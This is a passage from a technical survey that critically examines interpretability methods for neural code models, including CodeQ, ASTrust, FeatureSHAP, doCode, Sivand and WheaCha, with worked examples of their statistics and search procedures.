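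The earlier and published versions differ somewhat on the role of natural language. The earlier version reports that generated code showed no overall dependence on natural language, and attributes this to the model being trained only on source code. The published version concludes that models shift from syntax and self-dependence toward natural-language cues as the prompt changes.

The Java study uses BART-large, a network that reads a whole input text before writing an output text. The model writes a unit test for a given method, called the focal method, from the method's code and some of its surroundings. The categories are regions of a Java file instead of syntactic types. Over 1,000 samples, the focal method had an influence of 0.5, the signature 0.22 and the class 0.14.

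A programmer would hope for this ordering, because a test should depend mainly on the code it tests. It also seems easier to interpret than the Python results, since a region of a file has a clear boundary and a developer can decide whether to include it in a prompt. Its weakness, which the Python results share, is that regions differ greatly in size.

### Merging categories always lowers entropy

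Khati and colleagues support the use of categories with a measurement of entropy. Shannon entropy expresses how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Khati and colleagues report entropies of 18 to 21 bits for the token rationales and about 9.9 bits for the categories. They present this drop of roughly half as evidence that grouping extracts a clear signal from noisy token data.

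The fall cannot support this conclusion, because merging outcomes never raises entropy, whatever one merges. If $C$ is the category of token $X$, then

$$H(X)=H(C)+H(X\mid C).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the token given its category. It cannot be negative, so $H(C)$ is at most $H(X)$, and the difference is the detail lost by grouping.

If four tokens, `for`, `in`, `(` and `)`, appear equally often in a set of rationales, their entropy is 2 bits. Sorting them into loops and punctuation gives two equally likely categories and halves the entropy to 1 bit. A meaningless grouping, with `for` and `(` in one category and `in` and `)` in the other, reduces it by the same amount. Putting all four tokens into a single category called "code" reduces it by 100%.

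A useful control would assign tokens to categories at random while keeping the number and sizes of the categories the same. If the real categories had clearly lower entropy than a thousand such shuffles, the difference would need explaining, but entropy would still be an odd measure of meaning. A better test would measure how well a source token's category predicts the generated token's category, and whether the real categories predict it better than the shuffled ones. This should distinguish a grouping that captures something about the model from one that only shortens the list.

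The reported entropies are also too large to describe distributions over tokens and categories. The entropy of a distribution over 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, is at most 15.6 bits, and reaching the reported 18 bits would take more than 262,000 equally likely outcomes. For thirty categories the maximum is 4.9 bits, about half of the reported 9.9. The calculation must therefore have pooled a larger set of outcomes in both cases.

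An entropy of 9.9 bits corresponds to about 955 equally likely outcomes. These may have been the cells of a 31 × 31 table of category pairs, which has 961, or single values recorded for each of 32 categories in each of 30 trials, which gives 960. For tokens, 18 to 21 bits corresponds to between 262,000 and 2.1 million equally likely outcomes. These may have been individual entries in the rationales, since a testbed of 3,000 sequences would then have a plausible 87 to 700 entries per sequence.

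These matches are only suggestive. If the calculation treated every recorded value as a separate outcome, the entropies mostly measure how many values there were. The token matrices have far more cells than the category matrices, so their entropy would then be higher even if the rationales were perfectly clear.

### Two medians that do not fit together

Khati and colleagues give a second argument for grouping. The median probability is below 0.012 for the token rationales and about 0.07 for the categories, which they describe as a roughly sixfold increase in signal strength.

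Sorting numbers into groups does not change them, so it cannot strengthen a signal in this way. The median of a pooled set always lies between the lowest and highest group medians. If every category had a median of at least 0.06, at least half of the values in each category, and therefore at least half of all the values, would be 0.06 or more. The pooled median could not then be as low as 0.012. So if the category medians all lie near 0.06 or 0.07, they describe different values from the token median.

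One possible explanation is an intermediate averaging step. Many of the values are small and a few are large, and the large ones raise the mean but barely affect the median. For example, nine values of 0.01 and one of 0.51 have a median of 0.01 and a mean of 0.06. This explanation fits the earlier version of the paper well. That version reports that the probabilities for common categories clustered around 0.01 and that most of the category means were around 0.06. Averaging within categories and then taking the median of those averages would produce a sixfold increase even if the rationales were the same.

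Another possibility is that the higher figure gives each category equal weight. A few very common categories with low medians could then pull the pooled median down, while a larger number of rare categories with higher medians raised the figure for categories. The earlier version also provides some support for this explanation, because the least frequent categories tended to have slightly higher probabilities than the most frequent. Three quarters of the values were at or below 0.05 for the most frequent categories and at or below 0.064 for the least frequent.

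Categories can be useful under either explanation. A developer may find "this depends on loops" easier to use than a list of 40 tokens, and most of the 37 participants in Khati and colleagues' study found the explanations informative. This reason for grouping tokens does not depend on any claim about noise or signal. The participants' responses are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but whether the categories describe the model faithfully remains open.

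### Counts and what was available to count

The claim that codeparrot-small prefers shallow syntax rests mainly on how often each category appears in rationales. These counts mean little without a base rate, because a category that makes up much of the input will make up much of the rationales even if the model picks tokens at random.

The half-written function `longest` from the previous section shows how large this effect is. Counting each word or symbol as one token, and each line break with its indentation as another, the function has 34 tokens. Nine are punctuation and five are line breaks with indentation, together 41% of the input. Only `for` and `in` belong to the loop category, and only `if` to conditionals. A search that picked tokens at random would choose punctuation or indentation almost five times as often as loop or conditional tokens. Someone who saw only the counts might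 conclude that the search preferred shallow syntax.

The obvious correction is to divide each category's count by the number of times the search could have chosen that category. In the small matrix above, loops, identifiers and punctuation have two entries each, but the search did not have equal opportunities to choose them. Five tokens precede `print`, six precede `(` and seven precede the final `w`, which makes 18 opportunities in total.

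| Category | Times chosen | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| identifier | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| punctuation | 2 | 4 | 50% |

With this correction, punctuation is over-represented in the invented example and identifiers are under-represented, so the correction can strengthen a finding as well as remove it. Khati and colleagues describe a frequency analysis that collects and counts the rationale probabilities in each category, and gives each category's proportion, mean and standard deviation. They don't mention dividing by how common the category is in the input. Without that step, the counts show which categories supply many rationale tokens, but not whether those categories are over-represented relative to the input.

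Tokenization adds a further distortion. If the tokenizer splits a long variable name into four pieces, the identifier category gains four tokens that can enter a rationale, while a short name for the same variable would add one. Some of the apparent importance of identifiers could therefore come from naming habits. Dividing by opportunities would correct for this too, if each piece counts as an opportunity.

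The same problem affects the reported shift toward natural language. The prompts in testbed 1 consist of a signature and part of a body, so they contain few English words outside identifiers and comments. The prompts in testbed 4 contain only an English description, so the first generated token can depend on nothing else. Any model that uses its prompt will therefore show some shift toward natural language between the two. It would be more informative to measure whether the model uses the English more than its share of the available tokens would predict, and whether this changes in testbeds 2 and 3, which contain both English and code.

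#### Parse errors as a category

The prominence of parse errors is probably an artifact of how Khati and colleagues prepared the programs. One of their example prompts ends in `self.points[-`, with a bracket and a parenthesis still open. The model's continuation may not close them, and a model this weak will often leave code that does not parse. Tree-sitter puts text that does not fit the grammar under an error node and continues parsing.

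Error nodes come from the parser's failure to parse truncated code and are not part of the model's input. Attributing a prediction to "errors" therefore doesn't show a developer which part of the code mattered. An ordinary `for` or `if` inside the code that failed to parse may also lose its proper category. If that happens often, the counts for loops and conditionals are too low for a reason unrelated to the model.

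Docstrings placed before a function can also produce parse errors, so Khati and colleagues ran an additional analysis that separated the docstrings from the code and treated them as natural language. The number of categories was similar, and they found no effect on the overall distribution. This is reassuring for testbeds 2 to 4, but the prompts in testbed 1 had no separate docstring, and parse errors were the largest category there.

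A cleaner analysis of testbed 1 could parse the complete original method and keep the labels for the part that remains after truncation. This would label every prompt token correctly, but tokens in malformed generated code would still be hard to classify.

#### Frequent categories and high probabilities

Exceptions, loops and booleans have higher median probabilities than the most frequent categories, although exceptions are among the rarest. If high probability indicates influence, codeparrot-small depends on some of the elements that Khati and colleagues would call meaningful whenever the code contains them. The earlier version of the paper notes that frequency and probability do not go together, but it still bases its finding of overinterpretation on frequency.

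Reversing the verdict would be premature because the probability in a cell depends on when the search added the token, as the small matrix showed. Loops may have high values because they tend to complete a rationale that punctuation began. The rare categories also have few values. To ensure at least 100 values per category for the dependency tables, Khati and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from the existing values. If only six exceptions occurred in a testbed, drawing from them a hundred times would produce 100 values based on only six pieces of evidence.

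Each testbed has 100 prompts, and the model completes each one 30 times. These repeated trials show how much the results vary with the model's random choices, but not how they would vary with other programs. For claims about Python code in general, the sample size is therefore closer to 100 than to 3,000.

Even a corrected preference for indentation would not be an obvious fault. Indentation in Python determines which statements belong to a loop or function, so a model that ignored it could not tell where a block ends. An opening parenthesis is likewise excellent evidence that a closing one will follow. Whether these cues are shallow depends on what the model is predicting. Using indentation to decide how far to indent the next line is reasonable, but using it to choose between `<` and `<=` would be worrying. CodeQ's category matrix makes it possible to report results separately for different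 kinds of generated tokens, which would make such differences easier to see than a total over all of them.

#### Test generation and insecure code

Base rates could also change the Java results. Suppose, using invented lengths, that a typical focal method had 80 tokens and its signature 12. An influence of 0.5 for the method would then be about 0.006 per token, and 0.22 for the signature would be about 0.018, so a signature token would have about three times the influence of a method token. A developer deciding what to put in a prompt may want to know a region's total influence, but one who has to shorten a prompt needs to know the influence per token.

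In a smaller project, *Security and Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Danas (2024) applied greedy rationalization and a taxonomy of code structure to Python code with two kinds of weakness: SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run foreign code. The rationales fell into different categories for the two weaknesses, and Danas concluded that each arises from different aspects of the context and needs its own remedy. However, in this comparison, a difference in the content of the code could easily be mistaken for a difference in the model's behavior.

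Rationales for code that builds a database query may differ from those for code that builds a web page because the model treats token categories differently, but the two kinds of code also contain different tokens. Two groups of programs with different proportions of strings, calls and operators would produce different rationales even if the model treated every category alike. Comparing the insecure samples with secure code for the same tasks would separate the two explanations. If the secure and insecure versions of a database query had the same mix of rationale categories, the mix could not explain why the model writes insecure code.

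The distinction matters in practice because Khati and colleagues propose turning CodeQ into a code editor extension. The extension could warn a developer that a variable name had heavily influenced the generated code and suggest adding type hints or a clearer docstring. But a rationale shows only that the name was in a set of tokens sufficient for the prediction. To justify the warning, the extension would also have to rename the variable and check whether the generated code changed, which would take only one more run of the model.

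### Model size and the choice of categories

The Python findings come from a weak model, codeparrot-small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems with automated tests, it solves 3.8% of problems with one attempt and 12.78% with a hundred. A model this weak may well rely on indentation and punctuation in ways that a stronger model may not. Khati and colleagues use the scores to argue that accuracy alone does not reveal what a model depends on. This is correct, but it leaves open whether the dependence they found is related to the model's low accuracy.

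They respond to the question of size by saying that the two models serve to illustrate the method. They say that a larger and more systematic comparison could show how models differ, and they present CodeQ as one instance of a broader program of global explanations. This is a fair defense of the method, but not of the general statements about how language models reason about code that the published conclusion also bases on codeparrot-small and BART-large.

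Khati and colleagues acknowledge that applying CodeQ to larger models would take a lot of computation, both for the further training and for the searches. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which shares an author with the CodeQ paper, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues object that CodeQ and two related methods need access to a model's internal states or token probabilities, which restricts their use with proprietary models. Vitale and colleagues add that the results depend on how well calibrated the model is, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

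Choosing the categories is a matter of judgment, and Khati and colleagues treat it as a possible source of bias. Four of them reviewed the taxonomy using a method from qualitative research, in which people label material and settle disagreements by discussion. They also published the taxonomy so that others can change it. These steps guard against one person's odd decisions, but they cannot show that the categories match distinctions the model makes, because the reviewers were looking at code, not the model.

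Other groupings are possible, and the result of an entropy comparison depends largely on the number of categories. Ten categories allow at most 3.3 bits, and 200 allow at most 7.6. A coarser taxonomy would therefore tend to look more successful by this measure, although it would give a developer less information.

A token's category also depends on which level of the syntax tree supplies the label. In `for w in words:`, the leaf that contains `words` is an identifier, but the node above it is a loop. Labeling tokens by their leaves will make a model appear to depend on names, while labeling them by the statements that contain them will make it appear to depend on loops. Both descriptions could be right. A finding that holds under several reasonable taxonomies would deserve more confidence than one that appears under only one. Testing this would take little compute, since the mapping can run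 again on the stored token rationales without calling the model again.

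## Scoring syntax-tree nodes, prompt features and code properties

CodeQ searches for tokens, then groups them into categories. Other methods use larger units in the calculation itself, and their scores measure different things. ASTrust gives every node of a syntax tree a confidence score. FeatureSHAP measures how much each part of a prompt shapes the output, and doCode estimates whether a property of the code, such as containing a bug, makes a model perform worse.

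### Confidence scores for syntax-tree nodes

*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) presents ASTrust. The method takes the probability that a model assigned to each token and, like CodeQ, matches the tokens to leaves of the syntax tree. It then works up the tree, giving each node a summary of the probabilities below it. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) had already presented a similar method, ASTxplainer.

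Suppose a model writes `best_len = len(w)` and gives the tokens these probabilities: `best` 0.20, `_len` 0.90, `=` 0.80, `len` 0.55, `(` 0.95, `w` 0.30 and `)` 0.85.

| Node | Code | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `best_len` | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Argument list | `(w)` | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Call | `len(w)` | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Assignment | `best_len = len(w)` | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The model gave its lowest probabilities to `best` and `w`, but the median for the whole assignment is still 0.80, so a developer would have to check the leaves to find the doubtful part of the line. ASTrust can use the mean, the median or the maximum, and the choice also affects the paper's own example, in which a parameter list whose tokens have probabilities of 0.07, 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10 receives a score of 0.23. This is the mean, but the paper's definition specifies the median, which would be 0.10.

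This calculation doesn't change the input, so the scores measure the model's confidence in its output, not how much the output depends on the input. A score of 0.30 for `w` indicates that the model had serious alternatives, but not whether it chose `w` because of an earlier loop header or because programmers often use short names. The score is a useful warning only if the model is well calibrated. Palacio and colleagues state this assumption and cite earlier research that found code completion models to be fairly well calibrated.

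For global explanations, they ran 12 models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters on Python code from 2022 commits to 200 popular GitHub projects. They recorded the probability each model gave to each token in the code. The global scores therefore measure how well a model predicts existing code in each of ten categories. The table gives scores in five categories for three of the models, including codeparrot-small, which Khati and colleagues used for CodeQ.

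| Category | GPT-Neo, 125M | codeparrot-small, 110M | CodeGen for Python, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Natural language | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that models perform poorly on natural language inside code, and suggest short prompts or unbalanced training data as the cause. But their natural-language category consists largely of identifiers and strings, while the scope category includes closing brackets. Many names could fit at a given point in a program, but often only one bracket can, so even a perfect model would be less confident about names. Comparing models within one category is more reliable, because every model had to predict the same code.

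These scores can't confirm or refute CodeQ's finding that codeparrot-small relies on shallow syntax. A model can predict closing brackets well without relying on them to predict anything else, and it can rely heavily on loops in the context but predict poorly where a new one starts.

### Removing parts of a prompt

FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues posted in December 2025, changes the input. It explains a whole output, such as a complete function, whereas a greedy rationale explains a single token. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with commercial models.

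A component called the splitter first divides the input into features. GPT-4.1-mini splits English task descriptions, guided by a few worked examples. It must copy the text exactly, and a check confirms that the joined pieces match the original. For source code, the tree-sitter parser makes the method's declaration and each top-level statement a separate feature, so a loop with twenty lines inside it is a single feature.

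The modifier then deletes a set of features, and the model generates a new output from the remaining ones. The comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. For generated code it uses CodeBLEU, which compares word sequences, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For English summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares texts by the vectors a language model assigns to their words. These similarities replace the classifier's score in the Shapley calculation, which gives each feature a share of the credit, with all shares adding up to one.

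In one example, GPT-4.1-nano summarizes a Python method as creating a new compute instance and waiting for the operation to complete. The method's declaration, which includes the name `create_instance`, receives 45.53% of the credit, and the line that reads the operation's name from the response receives none. The model may therefore have taken much of its summary from the method's name rather than the code below it.

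Vitale and colleagues chose similarity over a pass-or-fail test because such a test would treat a program that fails both before and after a deletion as unchanged. But similarity gives little weight to small changes with large consequences. If deleting the words "the search is case-sensitive" removes a single call from a long program, CodeBLEU will hardly fall, and the requirement will get little credit even though the program is incorrect without that call.

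The explanation also depends on where GPT-4.1-mini splits the prompt. Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each prompt. The most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average, and all ten runs agreed for at least half of the prompts. But for the least stable prompt, the most common split appeared in only two runs. One of them also split 400 prompts by hand, and GPT-4.1-mini's splits were considerably closer to these than splits made at full stops.

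#### The noise test

A test of FeatureSHAP inserted an irrelevant feature into each input and measured how much credit it received. In one version, the feature was a nonsensical sentence, such as a claim about zebras that use sonar. In the other, it came from a different input in the same benchmark. The test kept only cases where the insertion left the model's output exactly the same, so that the correct credit would be close to zero.

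The explained models were GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters). They wrote Python functions for prompts from BigCodeBench and summarized functions from CodeSearchNet. The comparison methods were random shares, TokenSHAP (which removes individual tokens) and GPT-5-mini, which read the input and output and guessed the shares. The table gives the range of the four models' mean scores, where lower is better.

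| Inserted feature and task | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, generation | 0.010–0.029 | 0.044–0.102 | – | 0.161–0.180 |
| Nonsense, summaries | 0.017–0.049 | 0.041–0.097 | – | 0.173–0.194 |
| From another input, generation | 0.009–0.025 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| From another input, summaries | 0.017–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

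FeatureSHAP's advantage over TokenSHAP and random shares was statistically significant in every comparison, but the test's design may explain part of that advantage. To save computation, Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero, which keeps only the "essential" combinations of features. If these are the inputs that lack exactly one feature, then removing the inserted feature restores the original input. The test includes only cases where the original input produces the same output as the input with the insertion, so FeatureSHAP would assign the insertion almost no importance. TokenSHAP has no such guarantee, because it deletes one word from a nonsensical sentence, and nobody has shown that the remaining words leave the output unchanged.

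It is not entirely clear that the test used the one-at-a-time calculation, because the paper also describes limiting inputs to at most 12 features so that exact Shapley values could be computed. In an exact calculation with eight features, the guaranteed comparison would carry only an eighth of the weight, and a low score would be more informative. FeatureSHAP's median score was zero for every model, task and type of insertion. This fits the one-at-a-time calculation well, but rounding or rescaling could also produce it.

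Another doubt about this test is that a method can do well by judging what looks relevant, which is plausibility, without measuring what the model depends on. GPT-5-mini never saw how the explained model reacted to a changed input, yet its mean score was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight comparisons. The difference was not significant in two of those three, and in the third the statistical test favored FeatureSHAP, which more often gave the inserted feature no credit but made some larger errors. Vitale and colleagues point out that a language model can recognize an inserted feature because it does not belong with the rest.

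The test also cannot show whether the remaining credit goes to the right features. A rule that gave all the credit to the longest feature would usually pass, because the inserted features are about average length. Vitale and colleagues accept that a low score for irrelevant features is necessary but not sufficient for correct attribution. One could also insert a requirement that does change the output and check whether it receives a substantial share of the credit.

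#### Fewer pieces, fewer calls

Scoring larger pieces takes much less computation. An input of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible subsets, but if the splitter groups the tokens into eight features, there are only $2^8=256$. Removing one feature at a time would take eight runs, plus one for the original output. However, each run has to produce a whole program or summary, and splitting an English prompt takes another model call.

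The journal version of August 2026 adds a comparison with TokenSHAP on 400 inputs from each benchmark. Vitale and colleagues report that FeatureSHAP produces an explanation within a few seconds and takes substantially less time and money than TokenSHAP. These savings are easy to believe because FeatureSHAP works with fewer pieces, and they do not depend on the noise test.

### Estimating the effect of a code property

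A team might want to know whether its model performs worse on buggy code in general. This question is about a property of code rather than a token or a part of one prompt. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents doCode, which addresses such questions with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for telling causes from correlations.

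Suppose a model predicts tokens less accurately in buggy code than in fixed code. The bugs may be the reason, but buggy functions may also be longer, and longer functions may be harder to predict. Length would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

Let $T$ be 1 for buggy code and 0 for fixed code, let $Y$ be a measure of the model's performance, and let $Z$ stand for the confounders. For a yes-or-no property such as this one, the quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect,

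$$\text{ATE}=E[Y\mid do(T=1)]-E[Y\mid do(T=0)].$$

The notation $do(T=1)$ means making every program buggy, as opposed to selecting the programs that happen to be buggy. Nobody has to carry this out if $Z$ contains all the confounders, because then

$$E[Y\mid do(T=t)]=\sum_z E[Y\mid T=t,Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

The formula compares buggy and fixed programs that share the same $z$, then averages the results over all values of $z$, weighted by how common each value is.

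In an invented example, half the functions are buggy and half are fixed, and $Y$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss is 1.0 for short functions and 2.0 for long ones, whether or not they contain a bug. If 80% of the buggy functions are long but only 20% of the fixed ones are, the average losses are 1.8 and 1.2, and bugs appear to raise the loss by 0.6. Half of all the functions are short and half are long, so adjusting for length gives both groups a loss of $0.5\times1.0+0.5\times2.0=1.5$, and the estimated effect of the bugs is zero.

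The procedure has four steps: draw a graph of what influences what, use the graph to work out which quantity to estimate, estimate it, and try to refute the result. Palacio and colleagues applied it to ten models in seven scenarios. In the buggy-code scenario, they found a high correlation between bugs and performance but no apparent causal effect. They did find an effect of near-duplicates in the training data, meaning copies that differ only in details such as names, literals, layout and comments.

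#### The assumptions behind the estimate

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the graph. If programmer experience affects both the number of bugs and the predictability of the code, and nobody measured it, adjusting for length will not remove the bias. Each group also needs enough programs of each kind. For example, long buggy functions can be compared with long fixed ones only if the data contain both.

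Adjusting for too many variables is also a problem. Fixing a bug often means adding a check, which makes the function longer. Holding length constant then removes part of the effect being measured, so a result of "no causal effect" may only mean that bugs have no effect apart from the one that comes with a change in length.

The refutation tests in doCode address some of these worries. One replaces the treatment with a placebo, which should bring the estimate close to zero. Another adds a random variable as a confounder, which should barely change the estimate, and a third simulates an unmeasured confounder. These tests can expose an unstable estimate, but passing them does not prove that the graph is right.

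For a property of the input, a researcher can often avoid most of these assumptions by editing a program and running the model on the original and edited versions. Causal adjustment is more useful when the property belongs to the training data or the network, because testing it by experiment would require training many models.

#### A circular application to ASTrust

Palacio and colleagues later used doCode to validate ASTrust. They estimated how a model's confidence in each type of syntax affects its cross-entropy loss, controlling for the length of the code, its number of branches, and the size and depth of its syntax tree. Identifiers had the largest effect, at −1.78 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and −2.89 for CodeGen. The effects for closing square brackets were only −0.04 and −0.10. They concluded that ASTrust's explanations represent how models learn syntax.

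The negative effects have a simpler explanation. For a program with $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token. The ASTrust scores summarize these same probabilities, so higher confidence in identifiers lowers the loss by arithmetic. Suppose a 100-token program has 30 identifier tokens and two closing square brackets. Doubling the probability of every identifier lowers the loss by $0.30\times\ln 2\approx0.21$, while doing the same for the brackets lowers it by about 0.014. A large effect may therefore mean little more than that a type of token is common.

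Palacio and colleagues also say this analysis confirms that the models are well calibrated. But it compares a model's probabilities with a loss computed from those probabilities, without checking how often the predictions are right.

### Inputs, access and questions

| Method | What it takes as input | Access to the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTrust | Code, its syntax tree and the probability of each token | Token probabilities | How confident is the model in each part of the code? |
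| FeatureSHAP | One prompt or program, split into features | Outputs only, for repeated runs | How much does the output change when parts of the input are missing? |
| doCode | Many programs or several models, a property to study, a performance measure, and a causal graph with data on the confounders | Outputs or token probabilities, depending on the measure; often several trained models for properties of the training data or network | Does the property itself change the model's average performance? |

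## Deleting and editing code to find what a prediction depends on

FeatureSHAP deletes parts of a prompt to divide the credit for an output among them. Another method keeps deleting code as long as the prediction stays the same, and uses the remaining code as the explanation instead of a list of scores. It needs only the model's predictions. But code that produces the prediction on its own may have had little influence on the prediction for the whole program. Some later methods therefore also check what the model predicts without that code, and others replace code instead of deleting it.

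### Delta debugging

Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that makes a program fail until only the part that causes the failure is left. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, adapted the procedure to neural code models. Their tool, Sivand, splits the code into $n$ parts, with $n=2$ at the start, and repeats these steps:

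1. If one part alone gives the original prediction, keep only that part and go back to $n=2$.
2. If not, but the code still gives the original prediction without one of the parts, delete that part and lower $n$ by one, though never below two.
3. If neither works, double $n$, up to one part per token.
4. If neither works with one token per part, stop.

Suppose a piece of code has eight tokens, and a hypothetical model makes its prediction whenever tokens 3 and 6 are both present. No part is enough on its own here, so all the progress comes from step 2.

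| Code left | Parts | Deletion that keeps the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | none |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | none |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | none, so the search stops |

Delta debugging produces a 1-minimal result, meaning that deleting any single token from it would change the prediction, though deleting several at once might not. It starts from the full program and removes tokens, so its early tests use large pieces of real code, whereas greedy rationalization starts from one token and adds more.

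Rabin and colleagues tested four models on two tasks. Code2vec and code2seq predict the name of a Java method from its body, which they read as a collection of paths through the syntax tree. A recurrent network and a small transformer look for misused variables in Python. They point to where a programmer used the wrong variable and to the variable that belongs there. The results below are for programs for which the models' predictions were correct.

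| Model | Task | Removable tokens deleted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method names | 62% | 106 s |
| code2seq | Method names | 61% | 59 s |
| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 94% | 3.7 s |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 89% | 3.0 s |

The high percentages for variable misuse exclude the variable names, which Sivand had to keep because the model's answer points to them. Counting the whole program, the remaining code was between a fifth and a half of the original length.

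For the method names, the shortened code also had to parse as Java. The average search with code2vec tried 351 candidates, of which 37 parsed and 34 also kept the prediction. Far more candidates therefore failed because they didn't parse than because they changed the prediction, and many of the 38% of tokens left over may be needed only for the code to parse.

A slower version of Sivand deletes single characters. It shortened an Android method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate ();}`, and code2vec still predicted the name `onCreate`. A programmer could have recognized the original from its call to `setContentView`, or from the word `super`, which suggests that the method overrides another of the same name. The shortened version contains neither, so code2vec can predict the name without them. It may still have used them in the original, because deletion only tests whether the remaining code is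 enough for the prediction.

The shortened programs for the two misuse models contain different evidence of the same bug. In one Python function, the programmer had passed `mtime` to a function that should have received `name`. The recurrent network's shortened program includes the faulty call with `mtime`, while in the transformer's, more of the remaining code comes from the later assignment to `mtime`. This fits the fact that recurrent networks tend to rely on nearby tokens, while transformers can easily use distant ones.

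The code shrank by 65% on average for wrong predictions and 63% for correct ones, so a developer can't judge from the length of the remaining code whether to trust a prediction. Rabin and colleagues also compared the remaining tokens with an equal number of those that received the most attention. For code2vec the overlap was 64%, compared with the roughly 38% expected by chance when 38% of the tokens remain.

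### Deleting branches of the syntax tree

Sivand cuts code without regard to grammar, so most of its candidates fail to parse. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaces delta debugging with Perses, a tool that deletes whole nodes of the syntax tree. Perses makes only deletions the grammar allows, and it goes over the tree repeatedly because one deletion may make another possible. It stops when it cannot delete any single node without breaking the syntax or changing the prediction.

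The comparison used 350 Java methods with code2vec and code2seq. Sivand-Perses, the new version, removed 20% more tokens on average than delta debugging. It needed about five successful reductions per program, while delta debugging needed around 20, and more than 50 for long methods. For methods of around 100 lines, Sivand-Perses took 8 minutes instead of 17. These times exclude loading the model, which Sivand-Perses did again at every step, so the difference in practice would have been smaller.

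Rabin and colleagues then looked for key tokens, which survive in at least half of the shortened programs with the same predicted name. For `main`, code2seq's key tokens were `void`, `String` and `args`, all part of the method's standard signature in Java. For both `setUp` and `init`, the only key token was `void`, so it cannot explain why the model predicts one name rather than the other. `void` probably survived because a Java method has to declare a return type, so Perses could not delete it.

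The choice of tool can also change the explanation of a single prediction. Code2seq predicted `main` for one method, which three tools then shortened. Deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting tree nodes left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present these as several explanations of one prediction. Each correctly identifies code that is sufficient for the prediction, but a developer who saw only one would not know the others existed.

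Rabin and colleagues tested how much this matters by renaming one variable at a time to `var` and checking whether the predicted name changed. The table gives the share of renamings that changed the prediction, for the variables and shortened programs from Sivand-Perses.

| Model | Any variable, full program | Key variable, full program | Any variable, shortened program |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 11% | 18% | 47% |
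| code2seq | 14% | 38% | 65% |

Key variables affect the prediction more than others do, which supports the method, but renaming one in the full program usually left the prediction unchanged. Renaming one in the shortened programs changed the prediction far more often, presumably because the deletions had removed other clues that supported the same prediction.

### Requiring necessity as well

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, define an explanation that has to pass both tests. The name comes from wheat and chaff: the wheat is the fragment that the model uses, and the chaff is the rest of the program. If $M(P)$ is the model's prediction for program $P$, the wheat is a fragment $F$ such that

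$$M(F)=M(P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(P\setminus F)\neq M(P),$$

where $P\setminus F$ is the program without the fragment. The fragment must also consist of tokens from $P$ in their original order, and no shorter fragment may meet the other conditions. Some such fragment always exists, because in the worst case the whole body of the program qualifies.

Their main example is a Java method that adds an item to a list. The model, seq-GNN, has to predict the method's name. It combines a network that processes code as a sequence with one that processes it as a graph.

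```java
void f(int position) {
    List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();      // get the list
    if (position > mItems.size())       // check the position
        return;
    mItems.add(position, genItem());    // add a new item
    notifyItemInserted(position);       // report the change
    log("Add item;");                   // write to the log
}
```

The model predicts `addItem` with a probability of 0.743, and the next most likely name is `retQueue` at 0.101. At first, the log statement seems to explain the prediction, since its text contains almost the same words as the name.

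| Code given to the model | Predicted name |
|---|---|
| Whole method | `addItem` |
| Only `log("Add item;")` | `addItem` |
| Everything except the log statement | `addItem` |
| Only `mItems.add()` | `addItem` |
| Everything except `mItems.add()` | `retQueue` |

The log statement is sufficient but not necessary, because removing it hardly changes the probabilities. The call `mItems.add()` is both sufficient and necessary, so it is the wheat. A search that tests only sufficiency could have stopped at the log statement. Wang and colleagues report that when they removed Sivand's fragments from the original programs, the prediction almost never changed.

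#### The coarse and the fine search

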